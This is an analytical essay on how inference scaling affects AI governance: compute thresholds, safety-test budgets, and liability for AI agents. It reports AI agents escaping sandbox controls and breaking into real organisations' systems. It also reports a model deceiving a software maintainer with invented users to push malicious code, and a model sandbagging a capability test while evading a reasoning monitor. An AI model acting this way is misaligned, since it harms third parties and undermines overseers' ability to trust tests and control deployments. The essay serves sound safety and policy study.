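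Ord's position has become milder, and his later wording fits the evidence better. In February 2025 he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. In the October version he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" the thresholds and that regulators need not abandon them.

Inference scaling makes the EU threshold harder to update. It is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP is a reason to raise it so that regulators can concentrate on the frontier. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that used 14 times as many tokens at inference might match a regulated model without having gone through the same evaluations.

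Pistillo and Villalobos propose to close the gap by counting heavy inference towards the threshold. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request. If a developer uses 10^15 instead, they credit the model with two more orders of magnitude of training, which puts it at 10^26. (They call the increase in inference three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

Their baseline is too low for current models. A model of that size, trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters, has about 90 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. It reaches the 10^15 FLOP that puts it over the EU threshold after about 5,500 tokens, an ordinary amount of reasoning for one hard question. Nearly every agent based on such a model would therefore exceed the threshold.

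In the February version of the paper, Ord points out a more basic problem with the proposal. Training compute is a fixed property of a model, but inference compute depends on how someone uses it, so the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests instead a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning. Since the large providers now build adjustable reasoning into their standard models, this would come close to lowering the general threshold to 10^24 FLOP.

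Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that many developers would use inference to avoid regulation, since it makes every request more expensive. A rough calculation supports this for companies with many customers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, both models have the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the smaller one needs 14.4 times as many tokens to do the same work. Training takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP, but the smaller model uses about 2 × 10^12 more FLOP for each token the larger one would have produced. The extra inference cancels out the training saving once the larger model would have produced about 4.4 trillion tokens, or 88,000 runs of 50 million tokens. A popular service would soon reach that point, but an attacker who needs a few hundred runs would still use less compute overall.

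### Falling prices

The cost of extra inference is therefore a weak barrier for anyone with only a few tasks, and it is getting weaker. Ruiloba Portilla reports that Epoch AI found the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. His own estimate uses the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks, so it also accounts for how many tokens each model needs. By this measure, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

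The estimate of how fast prices fall is very sensitive to individual models. A weighted average showed prices falling by a factor of 32,000 a year, mostly because OpenAI's o1 had been so expensive. Excluding the score level that o1 distorted reduced that factor to 27. Even at that slower rate, falling prices would offset a 14-fold increase in a user's token use within about ten months.

These figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer model, so they don't mean that running an old model becomes 27 times cheaper each year. Prices for the newest models can rise, as Gemini 4 Argon's will when its introductory rates end. For a training-compute threshold, the model's age matters little as long as it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because either way users can get more each year from models below the threshold for the same money.

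### Copies, stolen models and unequal access

Ord also argues that the shift towards inference reduces a model's effect on the world when it first appears. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute for a given level of performance, the developer can run only 1% as many. Ord adds that the first systems to match humans might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them.

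The arithmetic is right, but the delay may be short. If costs fall 27-fold a year, a hundredfold increase disappears in about 17 months. AISI's cyber runs with the largest budget already cost only about $10 on average, and some of those tasks would take an expert several hours. At least for work of that kind, agents don't seem to remain too expensive for wide use long after they become capable.

Ord also expects model weights, the learned parameters, to become somewhat less valuable to steal. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of running a large service. For the same reason, open-weight models become less attractive to users who have to supply a lot of compute themselves. Ord recognises an exception for someone who needs only a few results, such as information for making a chemical or biological weapon. With extra inference,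 more models could be good enough for that person. As inference prices fall, a thief who wants to run a service is less deterred, and the exception becomes more serious. Theft and open release therefore remain a concern for misuse, even if they matter less commercially.

Ord's claim about unequal access is better supported. Under training scaling, a company that made its model ten times larger raised the cost of every request, and all its customers got the same model. With inference scaling, a customer can spend 1,000 times as much on one hard mathematics problem. He notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

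Falling prices don't necessarily close this gap. Suppose success rises by b percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, as it roughly does on AISI's cyber tasks. A customer who can spend 100 times as much as another has an advantage of

b × log₁₀ 100 = 2b

points, whatever a token costs. If tokens become ten times cheaper, both customers gain b points and the difference stays the same. It shrinks only when the richer customer reaches a plateau, and on tasks that level off early, such as the medical questions, paying more brings almost no advantage to begin with.

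### Inference used to make training data

When developers use inference compute to make training data, the extra ability ends up in the new model's parameters, so its users don't have to pay for the long reasoning each time.

Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program, by repeating a cycle of search and training. The program played 25,000 games against itself using a search that called its neural network thousands of times, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network guided the next round of search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is still a professional level. The network had therefore learned much of what the search could do, but it was more than 2,000 points weaker without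 it. Ord calls this cycle iterated distillation and amplification, and wrote in October 2025 that no lab had yet been seen to make it work for language models.

The EU counts much of this compute as training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the training total includes the inference used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

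Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a large difference to a model's total. If the generator is the same size as the new model, with N parameters, each generated token takes about 2N FLOP. If only one token in ten is kept, each kept token takes 20N to generate and another 6N to train on. The total of 26N is more than four times the 6N for a token of human-written text, so a model trained entirely on such generated data would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold with less than a quarter as many training tokens. This use of inference makes the threshold more effective, because it brings the models it improves closer to the threshold.

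Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would miss most of these gains when they come from later stages of training. They recommended it partly because fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most 14% for any language model that they knew of. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 in 2025 as for pre-training, which would mean a pre-training count leaves out about half of the total.

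The EU's method also has gaps. If a developer publishes its synthetic data, the compute used to generate it is left out of the total, because the Commission considers such data hard to tell apart from other public text. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one's outputs. A developer could train a very large model, never sell it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model's total would include the compute the parent used to generate private data, but not the compute used to train the parent.

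Pistillo and Villalobos had warned about this route before the Commission issued its guidelines. They estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten, though their examples range from a 60% cut to a factor of 50. They propose either applying the rules to any smaller model whose teacher is above the threshold, or making the threshold for distilled models ten times lower, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Either rule would depend on developers disclosing the teachers they used, including unreleased ones.

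Unreleased models are a problem even when the count is complete. The EU's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market or trains for that purpose. Ord points out that a company could therefore improve its internal models through several rounds of this process without anyone outside the company knowing how capable they had become.

Public data does not clearly show how far developers have taken the process. Ruiloba Portilla found that new models are getting smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of 0.58 a year, and that developers train them on correspondingly more data. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps developers generate a lot of training data but also helps them serve customers. The trend would therefore look much the same if no developer were training models in this cycle.

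## Safety tests run at a fixed budget

A training-compute threshold only decides which models need a closer look, usually a capability test. The test result depends on the tokens, tools and attempts the testers allow. A model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in the test can still show it when users give it more tokens, more attempts or better tools.

### From a test score to a decision

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry does this. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, run the model on them under chosen settings, and compare its score with a threshold.

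OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, rates Astra High for biological risk. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Astra was rated High because it passed the threshold on three of the four High tests and none of the four Critical tests. One of the High tests has 322 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.8%.

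A score above the threshold shows that the model has the ability, and more compute wouldn't change that finding. But a score below the threshold supports a decision only if better settings wouldn't have raised it past the threshold. OpenAI accepts this, and calls its results a lower bound that longer runs, more fine-tuning or a different scaffold might exceed.

Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the threshold of 80%. It had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version, without refusal training, on topics it trains its models to refuse.

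### When users have more than the testers had

The token budget of a safety test can determine whether a model is cleared. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the threshold is 20% and each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. The model would then cross the threshold at about 14 million tokens. In a test capped at 10 million, it would score 17.5% and be cleared, but a user with 50 million tokens could reach 30%, well over the threshold.

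A test at a fixed inference budget can't show what a model will do when someone later runs it with a larger one. Caparelli Piochi calls this the "evaluation staleness gap" in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The poster gives the hypothetical example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model that scored below the danger threshold on its own. Its deployer then adds code execution and web search, which let the agent try out attacks and look up newly published flaws.

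The Lean and web-research experiments described earlier suggest that a new tool or a better scaffold can greatly change what an agent can do. Testers can include only the tools and scaffolds they know about, which excludes any scaffold written six months after the test.

Users may also run far more agents than safety tests allow. In its most demanding cyber tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents. About two months after Astra's release, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days to write an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would be better than 64 at hacking, but no one can assume that users will stay within a test's limits.

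Falling token prices have the same effect more slowly. If the price halves, an attacker with a fixed sum can buy twice as many tokens, which adds about 5.4 percentage points in AISI's example. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A test budget that looked generous when the testers chose it may be ordinary a year later.

### What one success costs

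Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on cyber tests, proposed measuring the cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt with a budget of t tokens costs c(t) on average and succeeds with probability p(t), then

cost per success = c(t) / p(t).

With a tiny budget, almost no attempt gets far enough to succeed, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget becomes large enough for the easier successes. Eventually it rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake, is following a dead end or faces a problem it can't solve at any budget. The rise begins when additional successes cost more than the average so far. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on subsets of their difficult tasks.

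The following figures apply the formula to AISI's hypothetical model, on the assumption that success rises evenly with each doubling, every attempt uses its whole budget, and a million tokens cost $0.20.

| Budget in tokens | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
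| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the dip so they can measure capability without overspending. I think the dip is the wrong place to stop a safety test.

In the example, the dip is near 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds 8% of the time. A tester who stopped there would miss most of what it can do. The dip matters to an attacker with many interchangeable targets, who would do best with many short attempts. An attacker who wants a particular well-defended target will pay for long runs, since some of AISI's tasks were solved only above 10 million tokens.

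AISI's costs suggest that expense would stop few attackers. Its runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would cost about $1,000 per success. Even at $60 a run, which is more than any of AISI's runs cost, each success would cost $6,000. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and a few tasks approached $100.

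Newer models can also make each success cheaper. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately including a way to break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

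### What developers disclose about their settings

Outsiders can judge whether a test's budget was generous enough only if the developer publishes the test's settings. The table lists the settings given in the text of OpenAI's Astra card for six of its tests.

| Test | Effort | Attempts | Tools and access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Not stated | Not stated | Python, web search | Not stated |
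| ExploitBench (known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine) | Several levels, not named | 5, combined into one score | Source code, debugging tools | Not stated |
| ExploitGym (known flaws in other software too) | Not stated | Not stated | Source code, no internet | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit |
| SRE-Bench (working out what compiled programs do) | Not stated | 1 and 4 | Compiled programs without source code | Not stated |
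| Attacks on real software, supervised by experts | Ultra | Not stated | Source code, web, up to 64 sub-agents | No cap stated |
| PostTrainBench Lite (improving a small model) | Not stated | Not stated | One GPU, internet | 5 hours |

The card describes tools well but gives much less detail about effort and tokens. For some tests this hardly matters. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort tested, so a larger budget couldn't have raised the score. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots success against output tokens, so readers can see how the score grew even though the card doesn't state the token cap.

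The omissions matter more where OpenAI reached a negative finding. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, below the Critical threshold of 0.600, but a reader can't tell from the text how much reasoning the model did. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours, half the limit of the full benchmark. OpenAI used it as one of five tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research enough to reach OpenAI's High level, and concluded that Astra could not. A longer limit might have raised the score, though probably not enough by itself to change a conclusion based on five tests. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach that level, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

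Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses different thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, it separates help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2), and places Opus 5.5 only in CB-1. For AI research, the measure is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own development. This measure is based on the company's daily work, where staff can use whatever budgets and tools they find useful, so it is less exposed to the staleness gap than a test with a capped budget. However, it depends on how well staff have learned to use the model so far.

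*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "tracked capability levels" that trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The earlier trigger leaves some margin for error if a test underestimates the model's capabilities. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation among the areas the framework covers.

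Published settings can also be wrong. Six days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one section's "1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the first version would have had good reason to think a larger budget might raise the score.

### Finding a budget that is large enough

AISI recommends publishing capability curves instead of single scores, and one set of long runs is enough to draw them. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end of a curve shows what a well-funded group could do, while the low end shows what someone with little money could do.

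In a poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget a deployed model will have, and requiring developers to declare the maximum reasoning budget per call. The declaration would be only limited help because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the total. McFadyen and colleagues capped the reasoning in each call, and their agents could still use up to 30 million tokens in a run.

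A model can be more dangerous at a smaller budget than at the largest one. OpenAI told Astra to escape a sandbox secretly while working on ordinary coding tasks, and had a second system read its reasoning for signs of the plan. Astra went undetected more often at low effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention what it was doing. Testing only at maximum effort would have understated this risk.

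AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", meaning budgets beyond which more compute no longer changes the hardest tasks a model can solve. Even 50 million tokens wasn't enough on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, because all ten models were still improving at that budget. Results can also stay flat when the budget is too small. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only complete attacks would have seen zero at 5, 10 and 20 million, and might have concluded that more compute didn't help. Counting completed steps avoids this mistake. ExploitBench similarly gives credit for partial progress, but ExploitGym doesn't.

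Forecasting the results of long runs from short ones would be cheaper, and AISI is developing methods for this, but small samples make it difficult. Suppose 100 runs at 2 million tokens succeed 5% of the time, and another 100 at 10 million succeed 17.5% of the time. The fivefold increase added 12.5 points, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 30% at 50 million. Sampling error alone gives that forecast a 95% range of roughly 15% to 45%. If the safety threshold is 20%, it falls within that range, so the evaluator still has to do the long runs.

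Even a good curve applies only to the tools and scaffold used to produce it. A developer that adds a higher effort level, a new tool or support for larger teams of agents has reason to test again, whether or not the law requires it. Repeating every test after each change would be wasteful. The developer could sensibly start with the tasks on which the model came closest to a threshold, and run more tests only if those scores changed.

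### Objections to larger budgets

At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs of each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model, which is little for a frontier developer, though AISI agrees that the total grows quickly with the number of tasks and repeats. Finding enough time before release may be harder. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack in OpenAI's tests, and a median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted about 15 hours, according to Engadget. When AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, it didn't complete the part of the work that involved agents, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

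Another difficulty is that a test budget has no natural upper limit. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Someone can always spend more than the testers did, but a threshold usually concerns particular people with limited means. OpenAI's biological threat models already distinguish lone individuals, non-state groups and state programmes. A tester could estimate what each could spend, add a margin for falling prices, and read each one's success rate off a curve of success against spending. The estimates would be rough, but people could challenge the reasoning behind them, which they can't do with an unexplained token cap.

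Critics can also say that such tests are unrealistic. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial network access than intended. Mathur reports that, according to AISI, a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace its defenders. Some scores are inflated for other reasons. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had learned in training.

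Switching the safeguards off is easy to justify, because a test with them on measures the model and its safeguards together and can't show what would happen if someone got around them. The set-up error is a fair criticism of Zero Energy, and AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network. Tests can also be too hard. In OpenAI's attacks on real software, the supervising experts weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. OpenAI notes that in most AI-assisted work of this kind a human researcher directs the agent and keeps it out of dead ends, so a skilled attacker might get further with the same model.

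Increasing the test budget can't correct for a model that underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed deliberately without being told to. If that happened, the capability curve could level off well below the threshold, and a larger budget would only make the false result more convincing.

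## Who answers for an agent's settings

Once a model is released, several parties choose its settings, and an agent can do harm that depends on all of their choices.

In run C from the opening example, a company gives an agent 50 million tokens, internet access and stored credentials to fix a flaw in its web software. Suppose the agent also breaks into another firm's server. The developer trained a model capable of this. The company, as deployer, gave it the tokens and the access. A tool provider supplied the browser it used, and an employee, as user, set the task. Each of the four contributions was necessary for the break-in, so tracing the causes doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

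### What each party could foresee, control and prove

| Party | Could foresee | Could control | Could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model can break into systems, but not which ones this company would connect it to | Training, safeguards, effort levels and defaults | Model version, effort and tokens, if the model ran on its servers |
| Deployer (the company) | What the credentials open | Token budget, tools, permissions and approvals | Settings and tool calls, if the scaffold logged them |
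| Tool provider | That some agents will misuse a browser | What the tool does and how often it answers | The requests it received and the account they came from |
| User (the employee) | Little, unless the product shows what the agent can reach | The task, and any approvals the product asks for | What they requested and approved |

None of the four can reconstruct the run alone. For example, the developer may receive the tool results that the scaffold sends back to the model, but it can't check them against what the tool did. The firm that owns the server knows even less, because its logs might show a login from an unfamiliar address and nothing to suggest that an agent was behind it.

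In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's note to its clients, calls the risk "no longer hypothetical". After these disclosures, a deployer that gives an agent similar access will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

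### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently. A "provider" develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system professionally. The company in run C built an agent for its own use around someone else's model, so it would be both provider and deployer of the AI system, while the model's developer remains the model's provider.

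The duties are split the same way. According to PPC Land's summary of the Commission's guidelines, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds it into a system takes on those for the system. The Act is most demanding for systems it classes as high-risk. Once those rules apply, such systems must log events automatically, and their deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. An agent that repairs web software probably isn't high-risk, so most of these requirements wouldn't apply to the company in run C.

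Adding tools or inference compute almost certainly doesn't make the company a provider of the model as well. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a firm that modifies a model may become the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case. Read on its own, that test could cover tools, since GPT-5.6 Sol could prove almost nothing on the Lean benchmark without them.

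But the guidelines presume a change is significant only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and adding tools or running more inference uses no training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. The case-by-case wording leaves a regulator some room to argue otherwise, but the regulator would have to explain how a tool changes a model whose parameters stay the same.

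Counting inference towards the one-third threshold would make little difference. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing one in use, so a deployer would reach the threshold only after running as many tokens as the developer trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would take 200,000 runs the size of run C.

Most fine-tuning uses far too little compute to reach the threshold either. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The few modifiers who pass the threshold normally have duties only for the modification, but those who modify a systemic-risk model take on the full set, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines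 for GPAI Models*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may also have to comply.

A company can therefore fine-tune a model to refuse less, connect it to a browser and give it 50 million tokens without meeting the Commission's criterion. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, Ansari (2026) cites a similar criticism by Kontosis that the Act puts duties on developers but leaves responsibility for harm at deployment largely unresolved.

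### Where liability could fall

The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. A firm that has suffered a loss usually has to rely on ordinary liability law.

Under negligence, the injured firm must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. That suits a case like run C, where the company gave an agent live credentials when a test copy of the software might have been enough. Negligence is hard to prove, though, because the injured firm has to find out what the settings were, and there is little settled guidance on which settings are reasonable.

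A product liability claim would be made against the developer. The claimant must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. However, it compensates people, not companies, so the firm in this example couldn't use it. It would also be hard to show that a model was defective if it worked as designed under settings that someone else chose.

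Lawmakers could instead treat a deployer like an employer, who is liable for what employees do in the course of their work even when the employer did nothing wrong. The injured firm would then only have to show whose agent it was. The comparison is unfair to deployers in one respect, because an employer can question and retrain an employee, while a deployer can't retrain a closed model and often can't read its reasoning.

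Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who would start with regulation instead of lawsuits. They would first place duties on the original developers and offer voluntary guidance to the companies that build on those developers' models. They would regulate those companies directly only later.

Any of these approaches could include the simpler principle that each party answers for the settings it controls. Its main advantage is that whoever chooses a setting can usually prevent the harm most easily. In run C, the company could have withheld the credentials in a minute. The developer would have had to train and test a new model, and didn't know the credentials existed.

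There are serious objections to holding whoever controls a setting responsible for its effects. Several parties often share control of one setting. A developer could switch every permission on by default and blame its customers for leaving them on. Customers may be unable to judge how risky a setting is, since the developer knows far more about how the model behaved in tests. And a small deployer may not have the money to pay for harm its agent caused.

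### The 2026 incidents

Several cases in 2026 tested this principle. In May, June and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cyber tests got around the controls meant to isolate them, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI describes these events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what it found on 30 July. Irregular, the testing company that had worked with AISI on inference budgets, had built the test environment involved. Within days, Meta confirmed that Irregular was also involved in an incident with one of Meta's models, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

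AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case at the institute itself, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The fifth case is an OpenAI agent's breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released on 23 November.

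| Case | Access intended | Access that existed | Who had set it | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | No internet | Open internet | Irregular ran the environment; Anthropic told the model it was offline | Anthropic, for the fixes; Irregular, for the configuration |
| Meta's test | No internet | Open internet | Irregular | Irregular, for the configuration |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No internet, and no contact between agents on separate tasks | Both, after agents got around the controls | OpenAI | OpenAI |
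| Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Non-public files as well, through a flaw in the portal | OpenAI ran the agent; the Australian government ran the portal | OpenAI, which apologised |
| AISI's test | Open internet, with some safety filters off | As intended | AISI | AISI disclosed the case and listed its own choices among the possible causes |

#### One mistake, shared control

Irregular told Martin that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases arose from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The OpenAI incidents it meant are separate from the Hugging Face incident. By September, Irregular had added Google to the list, whose Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this makes the story about managing a supplier rather than about what models can do. In November, Irregular's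 chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day.

Irregular controlled the network, but it doesn't bear all the responsibility, because Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the model it had no internet access and put no limits on where it could look. Anthropic concedes that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs as the tests ran. Neither company noticed the incidents until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The two organisations Anthropic was initially able to contact hadn't detected anything.

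Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An error that took less than a day to fix had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

The three models in the July report also reacted differently to the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Three incidents on different tasks make a weak comparison, but still give a reason not to blame everything on the connection. Anthropic itself seems to have struggled with this point. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company told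 Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, then walked the letter back.

#### When the developer holds every role

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so nobody else could be held responsible. The case is still useful because OpenAI measured the effect of some of its settings. It had run the tests without the instructions, scaffold and safety classifiers that it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This strongly supports holding whoever sets up the scaffold responsible, although the measurement is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of test.

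Compute contributed too, because a large budget gives an agent plenty of time to look for ways around a task it can't solve. Agents running at very high reasoning effort accounted for most of the activity, and many were working on tasks they had little hope of solving. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

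OpenAI also had a warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what the agents' activity meant. The company accepts that the incident "should never have occurred".

#### When the access was deliberate

In AISI's case, the agents had exactly the access AISI meant to give them, so configuration error was not a factor. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report calls internet access a "deliberate part" of the test and notes that nobody explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

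Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, compared with about 1% for the other 79 runs. AISI controlled the access in all 122 runs, so access alone can't explain the difference.

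In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook an outside software project for part of the exercise and tried to add malicious code to it. When the project's maintainer refused, the model invented other users to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out.

Anthropic later replayed this run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's own notes to warn that real people could be harmed, its rate fell to 13%. Using another model would therefore have lowered the rate by 70 to 83 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by 70. These reductions add up to at least 140 points, far more than the original 83, because either change alone would have prevented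 most of the attacks. Experiments like this can identify who could have prevented the harm, but they can't divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%.

The warning was also in the model's notes, so the result doesn't show how well the same words would work in a deployer's instructions. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 stopped in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted clear evidence that the developers were real.

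#### Who tells the victim

The Medicare case is mainly about proof. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the message to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found it a day later.

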